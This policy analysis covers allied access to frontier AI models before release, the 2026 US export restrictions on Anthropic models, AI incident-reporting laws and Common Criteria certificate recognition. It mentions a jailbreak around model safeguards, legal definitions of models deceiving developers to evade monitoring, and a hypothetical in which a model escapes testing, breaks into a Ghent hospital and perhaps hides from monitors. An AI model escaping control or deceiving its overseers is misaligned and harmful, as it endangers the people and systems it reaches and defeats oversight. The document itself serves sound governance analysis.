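Access to the model would help defenders more than a warning would. A power company with early access could use it to look for flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, has argued that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If so, a careful institute that only queries the model remotely adds fairly little to the risk of theft, which is the usual objection to giving more users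 access. An institute that held its own copy of the weights would add much more.

### What the agreements permit

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 under which their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings afterwards. This is close to what Thurnherr recommends, because two trusted partners kept the sensitive work between themselves and reported publicly later. The testing depended on both companies agreeing to give both institutes access.

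The British and Australian institutes have a newer memorandum, from 2026. According to Digital Watch's *United Kingdom and Australia tighten alliance on AI security risks*, it provides for sharing information on frontier capabilities, working together on evaluation practices, and exchanging research findings and staff. The memorandum focuses particularly on cyber attacks.

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". That phrase is probably the most important in the document, because it gives the institutes a way to share findings that are too sensitive for ordinary email. Most of the Network, including Japan, Singapore and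 South Korea, cannot use those channels. The governments are more cautious about testing models together, which they promise only to keep "exploring".

None of these agreements gives one institute a right to see a particular model or result. They normally create no legal duties, and an institute that broke one would mainly damage its reputation. They also would not normally override a promise of confidentiality to a company. If OpenAI gave the British institute access to a model on condition that the results stayed in Britain, the memorandum with Australia would not entitle the Australian institute to see them. An institute that wants to be able to warn its allies therefore has to negotiate permission with the developer before testing begins, when it can still decline the terms.

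The arrangements with companies are voluntary too. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had already renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2024. The British institute has also often tested models before release. For example, in the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute, the US government, several private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards.

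### Whether American pre-release review is mandatory

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. But others have called the order purely voluntary.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, supports the second group. It directs officials to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.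 The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Access is voluntary under all these periods, so the change made the arrangement less burdensome without altering its legal status.

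Companies may still have felt they had little choice. The order's disclaimer limits only what that section authorises and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives pointed out in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

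The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early users. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. In August, officials met technology companies to settle the review process, which was to cover only closed models (those that developers keep under their own control). According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it was unclear how the government would enforce the process.

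The June order did not make review mandatory, but a company that refuses has seen what the Commerce Department can do by letter. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", which seems about right.

For allies, the order's choice of agencies may matter more than this dispute. The NSA runs the tests, which are classified, while NIST, the home of CAISI, has only a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary. CAISI, the British institute's natural counterpart, may therefore not have the most important results, or may not be free to share them. The order makes no provision for foreign governments. It does not forbid a developer from treating an allied institute as a trusted partner, but the institute would get access after the US government.

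### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic lost the right to offer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners only days after launching them. Mythos 5 was its strongest cyber security model, and Fable 5 was the related model for wider use. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that could let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. This account comes from public reporting summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

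On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The term "foreign person" included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

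Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the danger. The letter gave no details of the concern, although officials had described a technique that Anthropic, as quoted in The Stack, called a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor flaws. It argued that people already knew about those flaws and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, the developer would have received a full report and time to fix the problem before anyone took the product away.

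The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies that sell to China, but never one with such a wide scope.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A rule covering every foreigner goes far beyond that risk.

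The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

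According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the order covered citizens of allied countries, by name or by implication, along with everyone else. On a plain reading, that included the British officials who had just helped test Fable 5's safeguards. It is not publicly known whether their institute kept any access while the order was in force. Even if it did, British hospitals and banks could not use either model to look for their own weaknesses, though for the first two weeks neither could American ones.

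On 26 June, in a second letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised by DW. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that some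 of the commitments cover future models. The agreement left Anthropic with closer obligations to the US government than to any other.

### British testers lose access in September

Anthropic launched its next model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that American bodies had tested the model beforehand but the British institute had not. Jones (2026) notes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

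The same thing happened three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If it does, the policy may also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1.

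The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is reasonable, and the request itself only put Britain second. But the companies launched the models anyway, and by the time anyone reported the request, it was too late for Britain to test them before release. Testing in sequence is useful to the second country only if the first finishes early enough to leave it time before release.

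On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that companies could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times ran a Reuters story on that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies concerned. Butcher calls the original decision an order, while the other reports call it a request, though the difference may have mattered little to companies that remembered the events of June.

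### Dependence on one country

A government that relies on foreign models has to worry about both the developer and the developer's government. The British institute's good relationship with Anthropic did not protect it in September. A good relationship with CAISI might not have helped either, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June restriction, and the September request came from the White House. Having a developer based in Britain also offers limited protection. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Britain reportedly needed its access to DeepMind's models restored too.

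Countries that rely on Britain are even more exposed. Australia and Canada can learn from the British institute only what it has been able to see, so when American officials shut Britain out, they also cut those countries off from anything it might have passed on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June order may be only the start of governments treating AI development as a security matter. The October reversal is evidence against this, but it rests on an informal decision that the White House could change again.

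This dependence is easy to overstate. The June restriction lasted less than three weeks, and Britain apparently regained its early access within six weeks of the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anyone can test a downloadable model once it is released. The dependence is greatest for closed models in the weeks before launch, when a warning would be most useful.

The United States could reduce the problem without giving up its right to go first. Lutnick's second letter in June showed that the Commerce Department can exempt chosen partners, including their foreign employees, from a restriction within two weeks. It could write a similar exemption in advance for allied government testers who agree to protect the model and clear any disclosure with the developer. Britain could ask for a minimum period between the end of American testing and the launch. Even a week would let Britain run its most important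 tests and warn its hospitals.

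## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Testing before release will miss some problems, so governments have reason to want reports when a model causes harm, especially if they could not test it themselves. Cyber agencies have exchanged reports of attacks for decades, mostly by choice. The EU has begun to make parts of that exchange compulsory, and the first AI laws place similar reporting duties on developers.

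### How a cyber incident report travels

Suppose criminals lock the files of a hospital in Ghent and demand a ransom. The hospital calls Belgium's national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps it recover and tries to find out who else is in danger. If the criminals got in through a software supplier that also serves Dutch hospitals, the Belgian team warns its Dutch counterpart. It shares how the criminals got in and indicators of compromise, such as the addresses they used, but leaves out the hospital's name and anything about patients.

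An EU directive called NIS2 requires hospitals, power companies and other organisations in important sectors to report significant cyber incidents. A Belgian hospital, for example, has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the incident affects other member states, the Belgian authorities should inform them and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, while protecting the hospital's confidential information. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline.

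The Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on makers of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to notify a national response team and ENISA at the same time, according to ComplexDiscovery. The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours, and the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security.

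ENISA's online platform for these reports opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Until then, companies had mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Three months is too short to tell whether the compulsory reports are helping anyone.

The response team that receives a manufacturer's report normally passes it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances it can delay this on security grounds, and the European Commission set out those grounds in more detail in December 2025. The exception partly addresses an objection that dozens of security experts raised during negotiations on the law. They feared that a shared collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and tempt governments to use them for spying.

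These duties depend on where a product is sold. An American company that sells firewalls in Europe has to report to a European team, so the report reaches Europe without any government deciding to share it. Neither law requires the Europeans to then tell Britain, Japan or the United States. Response teams do exchange warnings with colleagues outside the EU, but they choose when.

### The AI reporting laws

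California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury.
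2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without human supervision or escaped control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

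The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly identical definitions. The main difference is the reporting deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report, and the period can start as soon as it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million in California. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones, according to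 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns that phrase into deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises:

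| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have less time to report a failing power grid than a death. A grid failure can spread, and a quick warning might limit it. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it still has the legal duty to report, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

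None of these laws requires the recipient to share a report with a country outside its jurisdiction, though they differ in what they allow. California's officials may send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include the British AI institute, although a state financial regulator would be an unusual source of such a warning.

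The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. But the British institute and CAISI are not regulators, so they might not qualify even with an agreement.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires national authorities that receive a report of any serious incident to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. The article covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

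### An escape in February 2027

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills at its offices in San Francisco and New York. The model escapes the test environment, reaches the internet and uses a flaw in a firewall to break into the hospital in Ghent. The hospital has to cancel a day's appointments, but nobody is hurt. It notices the attack that day, which is day 0. The company also realises what has happened that day and switches the model off. The company sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code.

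| Deadline | Who reports to whom | Does the duty apply? | Onward to Britain, Canada or Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Hospital to Belgium's response team | Yes | **No rule** (other affected EU countries only) |
| Day 1 | Firewall manufacturer to an EU response team and ENISA | Probably, once it learns of the flaw | **No rule** (EU countries where the firewall is on sale) |
| Day 1 | Developer to the police or a similar authority | Only with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | **No rule** |
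| Day 3 | Hospital to Belgium's response team, in more detail | Yes | **No rule** |
| Day 3 | Developer to New York's office | Probably not | **No rule**, but perhaps allowed |
| Day 5 | Developer to the EU AI Office | Probably | **No rule**, but allowed with some regulators |
| Day 15 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not | **No rule** |

The developer may not have to report the incident to New York or California, even though it plainly lost control of its model, because their laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It might still have to report if the model hid its actions from the company's monitors, but lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to provoke this and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. If the cancelled appointments had led to a patient's injury, the developer would have to report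 to New York by day 3 and to California by day 15.

The European duties are also uncertain. The AI Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so the company could argue that it has no duties under the Act. However, act legal reads the Code as applying throughout a model's life, including before release. The firewall manufacturer might also hesitate, because the Cyber Resilience Act concerns flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited, and it is unclear whether an escaped model counts as one.

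Britain, Canada and Japan are never entitled to a report, even if the model also tried to break into their hospitals. Nor do these laws require anyone to tell CAISI, though California could pass any report it received to the federal government. A warning would most likely come through the cyber agencies, with the Belgian team sending its British counterpart the addresses the attack came from. But the hospital may not know that an AI model was responsible, so the warning might not mention AI. The British AI institute would then have no reason to get involved.

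Even in Europe, officials might not notice that two reports described the same event. The Belgian team would have the hospital's account of the attack by day 1, and the AI Office would have the developer's account of the escape by day 5.

### What counts as an AI incident

The broadest of the widely used definitions of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard.

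The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance on high-risk systems that it aimed to align with the OECD's work on incidents wherever possible. The EU's list of harms is similar to the OECD's, but most of the harms must be serious to count. The California and New York laws set a much higher threshold.

Some real and imagined cases show how much the definitions differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

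| Event | OECD | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI in a $25.6 million scam | Incident | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| An AI system deletes a company's code | Incident | Perhaps reportable | Not reportable |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not used them | Hazard | Reportable under the Code | Not reportable |
| A model escapes and disrupts a hospital, but nobody is hurt | Incident | Probably reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |
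| A model tries to escape and fails | Hazard | Not reportable | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises California's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The criticism is fair, though a single injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The threshold is also lower in the part of the law that protects employees who raise concerns, where a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. An employee could therefore recognise an event as an incident under that part of the law even though the company does not have to report it.

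An incident inside a company's laboratory can count under all these definitions. California and New York also ask developers to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model. This matters because a company may use its strongest models internally for months before selling them, and outsiders would otherwise have little chance of hearing about a failure.

The Code asks developers to include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident, but it does not ask them to report near misses on their own. The argument for collecting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and may reveal the same weaknesses. For example, a report that a model can escape could serve as a warning if it is made before the model injures someone.

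The argument against such reporting is that models misbehave so often in tests that an office receiving a report of every failed attempt to get around a restriction would soon stop reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to require prompt reports when a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if no one is hurt, and to collect statistics on failed attempts every few months.

### What a common report would need

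Countries could keep their different laws and still use the same fields in their reports. The EU is closest to having a suitable form. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for incidents involving general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Code requires the developer to give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, its response and eventually the root cause. California's law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use, and does not explicitly require the model's name.

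Like a joint advisory about one model, the report needs an identifier for the exact version, because a name would not be enough. The Belgian response team and the AI Office could then attach their records to the same model. The hospital cannot supply the identifier, so the AI Office would have to send it to the response team along with the time and place of the attack.

The report also needs a severity scale that officials in different countries would apply in the same way. The Code's deadlines are a rough substitute, but they reflect urgency more than harm. Nuclear regulators have a better model, a scale from one to seven whose lower levels include safety system failures that hurt nobody. An AI scale could have one rating for the harm done and another for how many safeguards failed. The escape in Ghent would score low for harm and high for failed safeguards, which seems right.

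A field for the cause would help the recipient decide what to do. If the model worked as its developer intended but a criminal misused it, the police may need to act. If someone stole the model's weights, other developers need a warning because the same thieves may target them. If the model acted against its instructions, anyone running the same version needs to know. The developer may not know the cause on day 5, so the field should allow "unknown" and a later correction.

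Finally, the report needs a rule on who may see it. The cyber agencies' Traffic Light Protocol would work with little change if it applied to each part of the report separately. The developer could then let allied agencies see the addresses used in the attack and the model's identifier, but let only the AI Office see the description of how the model escaped.

A form does not oblige anyone to send it, so the laws would also need something like the NIS2 rule that the authority receiving a report informs the other affected countries. California and New York could send their reports to CAISI, which could pass a shortened version to its counterparts in the Network. CAISI would have to be willing, and the state laws would probably need to explicitly allow foreign institutes to receive the information.

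### Information-sharing centres and the 2026 survey

Companies could also warn one another. Banks, energy companies and hospitals already do this through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership organisations that collect reports of attacks, remove identifying details and send warnings to the other members. The White House proposed one for AI in July 2025. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had already recommended borrowing from cyber security more broadly.

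*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues for a centre, funded by membership fees, where AI developers would share information about attacks and near misses. Developers face many of the same threats, including spies, corrupt insiders and thieves who want their model weights. When one company discovers an attack, the others often do not hear about it until it happens to them. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates some of the leading developers, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its routine sharing.

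Their survey of experts ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The researchers first interviewed five people to draw up a list of possible projects. Fourteen participants at a workshop, half of them from industry, then helped expand the list to 68 and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted how many serious attempts already existed. They calculated:

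cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing attempts + 1))

The headline ranks are less informative than they look, because the researchers merged three projects after the scoring:

| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Governments give AI companies intelligence about threats | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| An organisation for sharing information, such as an AI ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
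| Protocols for sharing reports of AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Governments giving intelligence to companies ranked second in importance, but this is almost the reverse of companies reporting incidents to governments. The protocols are listed sixth in cost-effectiveness but actually came seventh, because the researchers included a higher-scoring project only in the importance table. A new ISAC ranked seventh in importance and scored poorly on cost-effectiveness.

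The importance scores are also fragile. Before averaging, the researchers converted a rating of 4 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. Government intelligence would have fallen from second place to fifth if one participant had rated it 4 instead of 5. The researchers acknowledge that their groups were small and that the conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings.

Some of the researchers who ran the survey work for a company that sells security testing, but they do not list incident sharing among the recommendations that closely match its services, so this conflict of interest is probably unimportant here. It matters more that participants rated sharing between companies and governments but did not separately rate sharing between allied governments. The survey supports writing common protocols soon, because experts thought them fairly important and much better value than a new organisation.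 It does not show that an AI centre would work, or that reports would reach other countries.

A centre run by companies could admit a French or British developer without a treaty, and that developer would get the same warning as its American competitors. Foreign governments, however, would get the warning only if the members agreed. Competition law is another obstacle, because a small group of rivals that regularly exchange information could move from discussing attacks to discussing products. Gekker and colleagues recommend defining in advance what members may share.

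### Whether companies will report

If a developer reports that its model damaged a hospital, the hospital's lawyers may be able to use the report as evidence. The Commission says that a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A 2015 American cyber law offers a more concrete precedent. It protected companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack if they followed its rules, though Congress has let that protection lapse at least once.

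The 2015 act shielded companies from liability for sharing information, but not for any carelessness that let the attackers in. An AI law could likewise keep the report itself out of court while leaving the hospital free to sue on other evidence. The hospital might then lose the best evidence it could get, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff for getting early reports, which help prevent further harm. The developer should still have to preserve its logs so that a court can demand them later.

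Developers worry that officials will leak their trade secrets, while outsiders worry that reports will be filed and never made public. Californians cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and even legislators may get redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined figures, and a similar requirement takes effect in New York in 2028.

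Cyber agencies deal with this problem by removing the victim's name, as the Belgian team did for the hospital in Ghent. That works because Europe has thousands of hospitals. But only a few companies are leading AI developers, so if a summary mentioned one escaped model at a large company, journalists might identify the developer within a day. Removing the developer's name would also make the warning less useful to an ally, which needs to know whether its own hospitals use the model. For AI incidents, limiting who may read a report will probably protect developers better than anonymity.

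The hardest problem is that companies may not report incidents. Voluntary sharing has a poor record even in cyber security, where most members of Luxembourg's platform had shared nothing with the whole community. The EU makes reporting compulsory, as California and New York are doing for AI. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

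A cyber attack usually leaves a victim who can report it even if the software company does not. But if an AI model escapes and stays inside the developer's network, only the developer's staff may know. California's protection for employees therefore matters more than a similar rule would in cyber security. The Code also requires developers to check the news, research papers and incident databases for signs of problems with their models, and to give users a clear way to report them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This should help with models on sale, but hardly at all with those still in development.

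If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing happened, the threshold was too high or companies kept quiet. Large developers already send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. With little extra work, the state could narrow down the explanation by requiring each developer's summary to include the number of times a model got past a barrier meant to contain it, even if that number is zero. A company that hid an escape would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

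## Recognising another country's security certificates

A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence, whether the product is an AI model or a firewall. Governments therefore often want an independent laboratory to test IT products before they buy them. Under the Common Criteria, more than thirty countries accept such test results from abroad, though how much they accept depends on the product and the kind of test.

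### From product to certificate

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a firewall to governments. It starts by writing a security target, a document that specifies which part of the product a laboratory will examine and lists the company's security claims for that part. One claim might be that nobody can change the firewall's rules without an administrator's password. The laboratory does not examine the rest of the product, even if customers use it every day.

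The company can write its own claims or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one class of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. Without a shared profile, two certified firewalls may have been tested against quite different claims.

The company also chooses how closely the laboratory examines the product, on a scale of Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). According to Securosis (2008), EAL1 means "functionally tested" and EAL7 means "formally verified design and tested". At EAL2 the laboratory sees an outline of the design and tries fairly simple attacks. At EAL4 it also reads some of the source code, and at EAL7 the company must use mathematical methods to show that the design meets the requirements. A higher level gives buyers more evidence that the claimed features work, but it adds no security features.

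The company then hires a laboratory licensed by a national body. The evaluator sets up the firewall using the company's own instructions and tries to make it malfunction. Patel (2026) describes this work in *SoK*, drawing on experience in an American laboratory. An evaluator might offer a device one encryption method at a time to see which it actually supports, or send it deliberately broken digital certificates to see whether it rejects them.

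The laboratory reports to the national body (in Germany, the BSI), which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The body publishes the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's detailed technical report. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration and does not guarantee that the product has no flaws.

### The recognition arrangement

Governments accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). It had 33 members after Jordan and Belgium joined in December 2024, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, and Cyprus joined in July 2025. Some members, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, both issue and accept certificates. Others, including Jordan, Belgium and Cyprus, only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts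 them.

The main benefit is financial. The product evaluation company atsec (2012) pointed out that a manufacturer can spread the cost of a recognised certificate over customers in many countries. If only one customer's government accepts the certificate, that customer pays the whole cost.

Members check one another's national certification bodies but do not repeat their tests. Before a new body can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members follow some of its certifications from start to finish, a process called shadow certification. Experts from other members then reassess the body about every five years. atsec (2013) complained that the rules did not specify how competent the bodies and laboratories had to be, or provide for oversight thorough enough to make their results comparable.

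A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, particularly when the product will protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use. If Canada refused the certificate of a German firewall for use on its military networks, it would still have to recognise the certificate when its tax office wanted the same firewall.

Recognising a certificate also doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product. *EUCC certificates*, a list published by the private certifier TrustCB, includes routers from the Chinese company Huawei that TrustCB certified in November 2025. The United States bars federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment because it distrusts the manufacturer, and laboratory results wouldn't change that.

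### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Members used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4 for any kind of product. Since September 2014, they have had to recognise a certificate in full only if the product conforms to a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories from several countries write together. Other certificates are recognised only up to EAL2, plus an optional check on how the manufacturer handles reported flaws. Members treat any of these issued at EAL3 or higher as EAL2, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*. Certifications already in progress could follow the old rules until September 2017.

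The members' management committee had agreed on this direction in Paris in September 2012. Its official explanation, in CCRA (2012), was that shared profiles would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective" results and that several countries could use them when buying products. All the members supported the profiles, but two unnamed members objected to the EAL2 limit.

An evaluation at EAL4 depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment about which code to read and which attacks to try, so a careful laboratory and a careless one can both report a pass. A detailed profile prescribes the tests, which leaves the evaluator less to decide. The change suggests that members trusted foreign laboratories to follow instructions but were less sure of their judgment.

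atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) objected to exactly this. It argued that some members wanted profiles so specific that they could "program" evaluators, when they should have been raising the standard of their laboratories, and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has no value. atsec sells evaluations, so it had an interest in keeping room for expert judgment, but the warning was reasonable. A checklist makes two laboratories more likely to agree, and also more likely to miss the same flaw.

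Members were slow to produce the new profiles. In August 2013, atsec found 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, none of the new kind. Members have since produced several, including one for network devices. The narrower limit took effect anyway for products without a new profile.

### Deeper recognition in Europe

A group of European countries went further under a separate agreement, known as SOG-IS after the committee of officials behind it. They recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4 for any product, and up to EAL7 in two "technical domains". One covers smart cards and similar chips, and the other hardware in tamper-resistant boxes, such as payment terminals.

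These countries could accept more because they had better reason to trust one another's judgment. Only a few national bodies qualified to issue certificates in the technical domains, and their experts met regularly with laboratories and manufacturers to compare attacks and agree on how to rate them. An evaluator in Paris therefore had a fairly good idea of which attacks one in Bonn would have tried. This took years of work on a narrow range of products and would be hard to repeat among thirty-odd countries and for every kind of software.

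The EU has replaced these national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which has operated since February 2025. National schemes had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. Existing certificates remain valid until they expire. Recognition used to depend on an agreement between agencies, but EU law now requires every member state to accept an EUCC certificate.

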